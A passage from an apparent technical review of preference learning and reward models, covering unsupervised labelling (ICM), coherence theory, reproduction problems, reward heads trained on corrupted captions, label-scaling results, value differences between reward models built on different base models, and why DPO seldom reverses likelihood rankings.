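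ICM's labels for 5,000 pairs beat 512 human labels by 15.2 points with Haiku and 6 points with Sonnet. This comparison is realistic when human labels are expensive, but it doesn't separate the effect of the labels from the effect of having about ten times as many pairs.

### Random errors and poems about the sun

Training can tolerate some wrong labels, so Wen and colleagues tested whether ICM's labels worked simply because they were accurate enough. They made a second set of labels with the same accuracy but with errors placed at random, then used each set as solved examples in prompts for Llama base models. ICM's labels always led to substantially more accurate judgments.

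They suspect that ICM's labels were closer to the model's own understanding of the task. If so, the result favours the selection account. A model that had to build a concept from the labels should do worse with ICM's systematic errors than with random ones, which tend to cancel out. If the labels only indicate which existing concept to use, labels that follow one concept throughout are a clearer signal than labels with random exceptions. But the test measured how models use examples in a prompt, and training on the labels might give a different result.

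The researchers also tested ICM on a preference it had no way to discover. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote pairs of poems, and the researchers kept only the pairs in which exactly one poem mentioned the sun. They counted that poem as the better one, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. With Llama 3.1 70B, ICM did no better than guessing. This is reassuring in one respect, because accuracy would have been high if the correct labels had leaked into the procedure.

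The poems also show a limit of mutual predictability. Wen and colleagues present it as an answer to the objection that many features are consistent, and it does exclude features that a model cannot infer from examples. But if the labels had followed the sun rule from the start, a capable model with a hundred of them in its prompt would probably have worked out the rule and predicted the rest, so that labelling would have scored well too. The search didn't reach that labelling because each new label followed whatever the model found most natural at that point.

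When Wen and colleagues started ICM's search on TruthfulQA with entirely wrong labels, the final accuracy fell only moderately, because later steps corrected the early mistakes. ICM therefore seems to move towards whichever concept is most salient to the model, and it works well when that concept is the one the raters used.

### Why coherent labels are often right

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work. They define the *coherence* of a set of answers $a_1, a_2, \dots$ to questions $s_1, s_2, \dots$ as their joint log-probability:

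$$\log p(a_1 \mid s_1) + \log p(a_2 \mid s_2, s_1, a_1) + \log p(a_3 \mid s_3, s_1, a_1, s_2, a_2) + \dots$$

ICM is closely related, but it predicts each label from all the others, while coherence predicts each one only from those before it. If a model needs 20 examples to learn an unusual rule, such as the sun rule, and predicts at chance until then, those early labels lower the rule's coherence by about 20 bits. The reduction is very small for a rule that the model predicts well from the start. Coherence therefore favours salient concepts directly, whereas ICM favours them mainly through its search procedure.

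Qiu and colleagues study a learner that has a few labels and many unlabelled questions. The learner looks for answers that fit the labels, with a penalty for answers that its starting assumptions make improbable. They prove that the worst-case accuracy guarantee is best when those assumptions are as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the process that generated the true answers. They argue that a pretrained model is the closest approximation available, so the supervision in these methods comes from pretraining.

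For preferences, the guarantee therefore depends on how closely the judgments in pretraining text match those of the raters. If the text makes a popular mistake or an irrelevant quality more natural than the intended quality, the most coherent labels will be wrong. The theorem is also about a lower limit on accuracy, so a method with a better guarantee is not necessarily more accurate on a particular dataset.

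### Contamination and attempts to reproduce the results

The Llama models may have seen the answers to public datasets during pretraining. Wen and colleagues could not inspect the training text, but they give reasons to doubt that this explains their results. The base models scored close to chance without examples, and the researchers had changed the question format. They also cite evidence that random rewards can improve the benchmark scores of Qwen models but not Llama models, and such an improvement suggests leaked data. Finally, Claude 4 Sonnet's pretraining text did not include Anthropic's preference data.

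Low scores without examples are weak evidence that a base model hasn't memorised the answers. ICM depends on knowledge that appears in a base model's output only when the prompt contains examples, and this could include memorised answers. The company's private data is a better test. ICM did well on it but fell behind human labels with the strongest model. Contamination seems less likely for Alpaca than for mathematics, because a model would need to have memorised which response people preferred.

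In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found a more specific problem with TruthfulQA. The dataset has several answers to each question, and ICM's consistency rule required two answers to have the same label if their correct labels were the same. In one example, four answers each name a different city as Europe's largest non-capital, and all four are wrong. The rule forces the model to give all four the same label, so recognising one obvious error reveals the other three labels. This weakens the 90.9% as evidence that the base model already represented truth. But the researchers also improved accuracy without the rule, by repeatedly using the model's own predictions as examples, so the leaked labels can't be the whole explanation.

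They then tested which parts of ICM are needed. On Alpaca, a single solved example with a random label brought the model's accuracy to within one point of what it achieved with several correctly labelled examples. The base model's main difficulty with these comparisons was evidently the format of the question. Correct labels helped more in mathematics, where they raised accuracy to about 68%, compared with about 61% at best for random labels.

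Shrivastava and colleagues also tried reusing the model's own predictions in this way and making them consistent after each round. Training models on the resulting labels closed 91 to 99% of the gap between an untrained model and one trained on correct labels, without ICM's search. Part of the original gap may have come from a flaw in the prompt, which ended with a space. Llama models usually attach a space to the start of the next word, so after a prompt that already ends with a space, a number is a more likely continuation than "True" or "False".

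ICM proved hard to reproduce. Shrivastava and colleagues used the official code and settings that Wen and colleagues confirmed, but the accuracy of ICM's labels on Alpaca rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled 256 examples. A researcher without preference labels could not measure this accuracy and so would not know when to stop the search. Other researchers told Shrivastava and colleagues of similar problems. The search is also slow, because each step requires a new prediction for every label already in the set. Labelling 256 examples with the 70-billion-parameter model took hours on four high-end processors, while the simpler method labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

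All these comparisons used roughly 2,000 training examples. With about 30,000, accuracy rose by around ten points for models trained on correct labels. The simpler label-free methods mostly did not improve, and some fell to 50 to 55%. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at this scale. They conclude that models probably learn something new from larger training sets, rather than only selecting a concept they already have.

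### When the wrong concept is more salient

The datasets in these studies contained no concept that obviously competed with the intended one. *Three Concrete Challenges* added competing concepts. It tested probes and the repeated use of a model's own predictions, all with Llama 3.1 base models.

For school mathematics, the researchers added an irrelevant feature to one of two solutions, chosen at random. When the prompt stated that a character agreed with the chosen solution, most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. A character's opinion is probably the most salient of these features because it is often relevant to whether something is true.

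The methods failed more clearly on a set of political statements. The researchers asked for either the political leaning of each statement or its factual correctness, but the predictions of nearly every method matched political leaning better even when the question was about correctness. On online comments, most methods tracked toxicity at least as well as sexual explicitness when asked about explicitness. The exception was reusing the model's own predictions, so the wording of a question can sometimes lead a method to the intended concept instead of a competing one.

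The researchers also mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would give the opinions scores in the middle, but the methods scored them about as confidently as the mathematics. A judge trained on its own labels may similarly express a strong preference without any basis when two responses are equally good or the choice depends on taste, as is often the case in preference data.

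### Learning from deliberate damage

A researcher can also create pairs with a known winner by damaging good text. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, did this for models that process both images and text. They took human-written image captions and changed small details, such as turning "two brown horses beside a red fence" into "two brown horses beside a blue fence". They also shuffled a caption's sentences, ended it with part of another caption, or replaced it with a caption from a different image.

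They kept the weights of Qwen3-VL, an instruction-tuned model, fixed. They averaged the hidden representations of each caption's tokens at one layer, then trained a *linear head*, a weighted sum of the resulting numbers, to score original captions above damaged ones. For the smallest model, they trained only 2,048 weights. The table compares the head on the 32-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on three benchmarks for judging responses about images.

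| Benchmark | Linear head | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Multimodal RewardBench | 73.3% | 72.8% |
| VL-RewardBench | 72.4% | 65.8% |
| MMRB2, average of four tasks | 59.9% | 59.7% |

Only the lead on VL-RewardBench is large enough to be meaningful. On MMRB2, prompting the same Qwen model to judge the responses gave 64.6%, so the head did not capture everything the model could use. The result also depends on labels. Qwen3-VL had already gone through instruction tuning, which may have included preference training. Li and colleagues also used the labels of Multimodal RewardBench to choose the layer, which made a difference of 5.8 points in a test on the 4-billion-parameter model. They therefore treat the other two benchmarks as the fair tests.

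The damage is itself a source of preference information, because the researchers decide which changes make a caption worse. The mathematics shows what the head learns from them. If the score could take any form, the best one for distinguishing original captions from damaged ones would be

$$s(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} + C,$$

where $p$ is the probability of response $y$ among the originals, $q$ is its probability among the damaged versions, and $\beta$ and $C$ are constants. This is a log-ratio score, so any difference between the two groups affects it, whether or not the difference has anything to do with quality.

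Li and colleagues trained a head to prefer human captions to captions written by a model, and it scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, well below chance. Changing one word in a human caption avoids this problem because the author, style and length stay the same. Using only captions from other images as the rejected examples also failed. The head learned to tell them from the correct captions with 99% accuracy, but it did slightly worse on the benchmark than a likelihood ranking from the untrained model.

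Sensible kinds of damage can still produce different rewards. Li and colleagues trained two heads on separate parts of the same data, dividing the pairs by how much the damage lowered the match between caption and image, as measured by another model. After the researchers excluded two categories, the heads effectively tied on Multimodal RewardBench, at 59.7% and 60.3%. But the first scored 72.0% at judging hallucinations (descriptions of things that aren't in the image) and the second scored 78.4%. On reasoning, the first led by 63.4% to 56.8%.

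Since the model's parameters never changed, both heads could use only features it already had. As in the weighting account, the training pairs determined how much weight each feature received. Two different sets of weights led to almost the same benchmark score. Some weights varied for no apparent reason. On the benchmark's pairs about safety and bias, a head on the 2-billion-parameter model scored 99.8% and one on the 8-billion-parameter model scored 18.7%. One favoured shorter responses and the other longer ones, although their training used the same kinds of damage.

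Heads with better benchmark scores were also not always more useful. Li and colleagues trained another head to tell good outputs of Qwen models from bad ones for the same prompt. About 70% of the training pairs were right and wrong answers to questions. The rest were captions, which an automatic check sorted by whether they mentioned objects that weren't in the image. Choosing captions with this head reduced the rate of such errors by 5.1 points compared with the model's ordinary output, while the heads trained on damaged captions did not reduce it. Yet this head scored 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, while two of the heads trained on damaged captions scored 66.9% and 68.2%. The same automatic check labelled the training captions and measured the errors, so the gain may not extend to other kinds of mistake.

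## What changes when preference labels are added

The heads trained on damaged captions reweighted features that a fixed model already had. Researchers can train a head on preference labels in the same way, or use the labels to retrain the whole model. Either way, the result depends on how many labels there are, what they cover and which model the training starts from.

### How rankings improve with more labels

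In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) trained linear probes on 500 labelled pairs from each of three datasets. The table gives pairwise accuracy for versions of Qwen3 0.6B. The classifier used the same 500 pairs as the probe, but its training also changed how the model processes text.

| | Anthropic's data | Nectar | UltraFeedback |
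|---|---|---|---|
| Asked to judge, no labels | 49.6% | 49.8% | 50.2% |
| Linear probe, 500 labels | 57.7% | 75.3% | 62.1% |
| Classifier, 500 labels | 56.5% | 85.5% | 57.2% |

A probe can only reweight what is already in a model's representations, so the model had information about preferences that did not appear in its answers. Probes were about as accurate on pretrained models as on preference-trained ones. Memorised labels probably don't explain this accuracy, because a probe on Llama 2 reached 78.3% on Nectar, a dataset released four months after the model.

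On Anthropic's data, the probes reached only 57 to 62%. They probably missed much of the preference information, since a trained reward model has scored much higher on the helpfulness part of that data, though Galatolo and Beloucif consider the probes' results close to the limit set by noisy labels. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) reports 61% for a linear probe on another fixed model, and about 65% for a small neural network that scored each reply.

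Retraining the whole model may take more labels before it has much effect. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained reward models on labels from a larger reward model instead of human raters. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, models of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped, but repeating the same comparisons four times didn't, so the limit was the number of labels rather than the number of training steps.

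These labels contained no random errors. In the ideal case of the counting argument, ten such labels could pick one concept out of 1,000, so actual training was far less efficient. Larger models did not pass the threshold much earlier than smaller ones, although Gao and colleagues note that this contradicts some of OpenAI's other internal findings.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran a similar experiment with newer models. They trained Qwen3 base models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again with a large reward model as the rater. Each trained model then picked the response it rated highest from up to 8,192 responses to a new prompt, and the large reward model scored that response.

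The improvement over an average response increased linearly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. On such a curve, half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons comes by about 10,000, and the other half takes 290,000 more. The curve had much the same shape when random errors changed about a third of the labels.

Runs with more labels also had more varied prompts and longer training, so the curve shows the combined effect of all three. Every 300 comparisons came from one prompt, and each training step used 600 comparisons. The smallest run therefore used two prompts and updated the weights once, while the largest used 1,000 prompts and updated them 500 times.

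*ResponseRank* (2025) gives benchmark scores for a standard Bradley-Terry reward model trained on different shares of one dataset:

| Share of the training pairs | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 33.2% | 37.7% | 43.4% | 48.6% | 51.6% | 52.6% |

Each doubling up to 80% added at least four points, so the early plateau that the selection account predicts did not appear. Bai and colleagues also found that accuracy on Anthropic's data rose by a roughly constant amount with each doubling, although their models had already gone through a separate stage of preference training. Malik and colleagues used two sets of pairs, one of 270,000 and one of 80,000. Their reward models were worse when trained on only part of either set, and better when trained on both full sets combined.

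A different training method can reduce the number of labels needed. *GFRIEND* (2025) describes a judge trained on about 3,000 examples from a set of 80,000. In some cases, the judge matched or beat published reward models trained on a full dataset. The large label counts in the other studies may therefore partly reflect inefficient training rather than how much a model has to learn.

### Values that differ by base model

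Reward models that score well on the same benchmark can favor different values. Christian and colleagues studied ten leading reward models from RewardBench, six built on Meta's Llama 3 models and four on Google's Gemma 2. They had each reward model score single words as answers to 54 versions of a question about the best or worst thing ever. The words came from a dictionary that psychologists use to study two kinds of value. *Agency* concerns a person's own goals and includes words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability". *Communion* concerns relationships and includes "love", "family" and "friendship".

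When the question was about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the question was about the worst thing. This suggests a difference in values, because a model that simply gave certain words high scores would have done so for both questions.

The differences had a Cohen's $d$ of 0.40 to 0.43, where $d$ is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the values. If both groups follow bell curves, a $d$ of 0.4 means that a random value from the higher group exceeds one from the lower group about 61% of the time, so the groups overlap considerably. Among each model's ten highest-scoring words, the Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words. The Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency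 words, so communion words were more common at the top of the list even for them.

A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less clear results. For questions about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, and words about care, loyalty and sanctity lower. Only the difference on care clearly reversed for questions about the worst thing. The other differences may reflect how the models score particular words more than they reflect moral preferences.

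The split between agency and communion was already present before reward training. Christian and colleagues measured the log-probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 nouns from the first dictionary. They found the same pattern in both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions. Preference labels could have affected the pretrained versions only indirectly, for example through chatbot transcripts in the pretraining text.

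### "Freedom" and "Love" in 21 comparisons

To compare two models directly, Christian and colleagues used their weighted log-ratio. If the first model gives a word a probability of $p$ and the second gives it $q$, the score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p).$$

A word that rises from 10% to 50% scores 0.48.

One test of the score used a model with a known change. It compared the original Gemma 2 2B with a copy trained to answer questions about the best thing with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" or "hierarchy". On new versions of the question, the ten highest-scoring tokens were those ten words.

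They then compared seven instruction-tuned Llama 3 models with three instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models, using the question about the greatest thing ever. In all 21 combinations, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love", meaning that the Llama model favoured "Freedom" relative to the Gemma model. "Love" was one of the two lowest-scoring tokens in every combination, and "Freedom" was among the highest in 17. The gap generally grew with the size of either model. For Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" scored 0.50 against the smallest Gemma model and 1.29 against the largest.

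The 21 combinations reuse the same ten models, so their results are not independent. All ten models had gone through instruction tuning, so this comparison alone can't show that the difference came from pretraining. The log-probabilities of the pretrained models are better evidence of that, but they come from only one small model in each family.

### How far training narrows the gap

Christian and colleagues next trained their own reward models, starting from the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They trained both on the same comparisons, in the same order and with the same settings. One pair was trained on about 77,000 comparisons collected by the developer Skywork.

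The gap between the two models' rankings of agency and communion words was widest at the first checkpoint, after 1,000 steps. It narrowed until about step 4,000 and then levelled off without closing. Each model had seen about 64,000 comparisons by then, so the gap stopped narrowing before the training data started to repeat.

Training made the two models' rankings more similar. The Gemma-based model ranked "choice" higher than before and "neighbors" and "volunteers" lower. The Llama-based model ranked "families" and "marriages" higher and "accuracy" lower.

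More data narrowed the gap further. The researchers trained other models on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a second dataset, and it took about 100,000 to mitigate the difference between Llama and Gemma. The source of the data mattered little. But a reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B, which favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one, still differed from the others after training on the largest set. In the Skywork run, its gap did not narrow at all.

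A gap between Llama and Gemma also remained in reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their method included a penalty that preserves a model's ability to generate text. The penalty may also have preserved the models' original values, so ordinary training on as many comparisons might not leave the same gap.

When answers are single words, researchers can score every possible answer, so the results don't depend on which responses a model writes. But most preference data consists of longer responses to practical requests. Few of the labels can have much to do with whether "freedom" is a better answer than "love", so a model may keep its original ranking of those words even if the labels have greatly changed how it judges ordinary responses.

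Scores for single words also can't show how much agency or communion would affect a reward model's score for a long answer that must also be accurate and clear. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* found similar patterns in high-scoring answers of up to nine tokens, but these are still much shorter than most chatbot responses.

*Value Drifts* (2025) offers further evidence that the content of the labels matters. Widely used preference datasets barely changed the values models expressed, because the preferred and rejected responses expressed similar values. Synthetic data with a larger difference in values between the two responses could override what the models had learned in earlier tuning.

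### Why DPO seldom reverses a likelihood ranking

The starting model influences DPO more directly, because DPO penalises departures from it. In Chen and colleagues' formula for ideal tuning, the labels change the log of the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's by $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the share of raters who prefer the winner.

Suppose this log-ratio is −20 before tuning, which could easily happen if the winner is 20 tokens longer and the extra tokens have an average log-probability of −1. If 75% of raters prefer the winner, $\log(p/(1-p))$ is $\log 3$, or about 1.1. The table shows the result for two values of $\beta$.

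| | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio of winner to loser before tuning | −20 | −20 |
| Change from the labels | +11 | +22 |
| Log-ratio of winner to loser after tuning | −9 | +2 |
| Implicit reward of winner minus loser | 1.1 | 1.1 |

With $\beta$ at 0.1, the losing response drops from about 485 million times as likely as the winning response to about 8,000 times as likely, so the likelihood ranking is still wrong. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the winning response becomes about seven times as likely as the losing one.

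The implicit reward ranks the responses correctly in both cases, even though the likelihood ranking is wrong in the first. The implicit reward equals $\beta$ times the change in log-likelihood from tuning, and a reward difference of 1.1 corresponds to the raters' 75% preference. A tuned model's likelihood ranking can therefore be little better than a base model's even if its implicit reward is much more accurate.

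Chen and colleagues also explain why training loss can fall without many rankings reversing. DPO's loss on a pair starts at 0.69 and, with $\beta$ at 0.1, must fall below 0.13 before the ranking in this example reverses. But a model that has learned the 75% preference exactly has a loss of 0.29 on the pair, and a model with a lower loss would overstate the preference.

In practice, training corrected few rankings. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's data and followed 1,000 of the training pairs. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially wrong rankings when the loss on unseen pairs was lowest. It had mostly widened the reward margin on pairs the model already ranked correctly. Later training corrected more rankings, but by then the model was overfitting.

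Correcting more rankings did not always produce a better chatbot. Early in training, the accuracy of the likelihood ranking rose along with the model's win rate, which is how often GPT-4 preferred its responses to those of a comparison model. Once the model had moved further from its starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

### Training one model on opposing preferences

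Preference labels can teach a model an arbitrary rule that label-free training could not discover, such as preferring poems about the sun. Researchers can also use labels to train the same starting model towards either of two opposing rankings. Bai and colleagues did this with helpfulness and harmlessness, using 42,000 comparisons each time and varying the share about helpfulness from 0 to 100%.

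Reward models trained only on helpfulness scored far below 50% on the harmlessness pairs, and vice versa. Since the models started out the same, the labels must have determined which quality took priority when the two conflicted. This fits the weighting account, though a model could also have learned a new feature from so many labels.

Models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels did well on both kinds of pair, and larger models were less sensitive to the proportions. When the researchers gave the harmlessness labels ten times as much weight in training, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion. They suggest that reward models may learn to recognise the kind of request and score the response accordingly. The weight on each quality would then depend on the request, unlike in the simplest version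 of the weighting account.

Not all preferences conflict in this way. Large reward models trained on both Anthropic's conversations and OpenAI's comparisons of summaries did as well on each dataset as models trained only on that one.

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues trained base models on the opinions of opposing groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, using survey questions on which the two groups' majority answers differed. They prepared eleven datasets in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0 to 100%. They first trained every model on example answers, then trained some further with DPO or GRPO, a reinforcement learning method.

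On questions covered in training, the models gave the majority group's answers more often than the data did. If 70% of the examples came from one group, a model typically gave that group's answer more than 70% of the time. Its answers also shifted towards that group's on questions not covered in training. The base models had probably learned from ordinary text which opinions tend to go together, so the examples could indicate which group's outlook to adopt as well as teach individual answers. This is evidence for selection, but it comes from training on example answers as well as preference labels.

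The researchers then tried to remove these preferences. They started from eleven versions of Llama 3.1 8B, which ranged from always siding with Republicans to almost always siding with Democrats. A second round of training on example answers could balance any of them when Democratic answers made up 40 to 60% of the data. DPO on evenly split data left the models close to where they had started. The most one-sided models became balanced only when the DPO data contained a clear majority of answers from the other side.

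The formula for ideal DPO training predicts this. If the labels are evenly split, $p$ is 50% and $\log(p/(1-p))$ is zero, so the model's odds stay the same. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a model that starts out 99 times as likely to give one group's answer as the other's would become balanced only if about 61% of the labels favoured the less likely answer. Unlike DPO, training on example answers doesn't penalize the model for moving away from its starting point, so the model follows the new data more closely.

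In some of the models, GRPO could not restore balance with any mixture of data. GRPO compares several answers a model has written to the same question and rewards the better ones. A strongly one-sided model may give the same answer every time, leaving GRPO no alternative to reward.

Preference training may also make other people's preferences harder to detect. Galatolo and Beloucif examined PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people with diverse backgrounds. In pretrained models, the average representation of the chosen responses differed clearly from that of the rejected ones, but in tuned models this difference was much smaller or absent. On standard preference datasets, by contrast, tuning increased the distance between the two averages by up to 40%.

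Galatolo and Beloucif conclude that tuned models are poor judges of preferences that differ from those in their training, but the distance between averages is weak evidence for this. On the standard datasets, tuning increased the distance but left the probes about as accurate as before, so a smaller distance on PRISM doesn't necessarily mean the model has lost the information.
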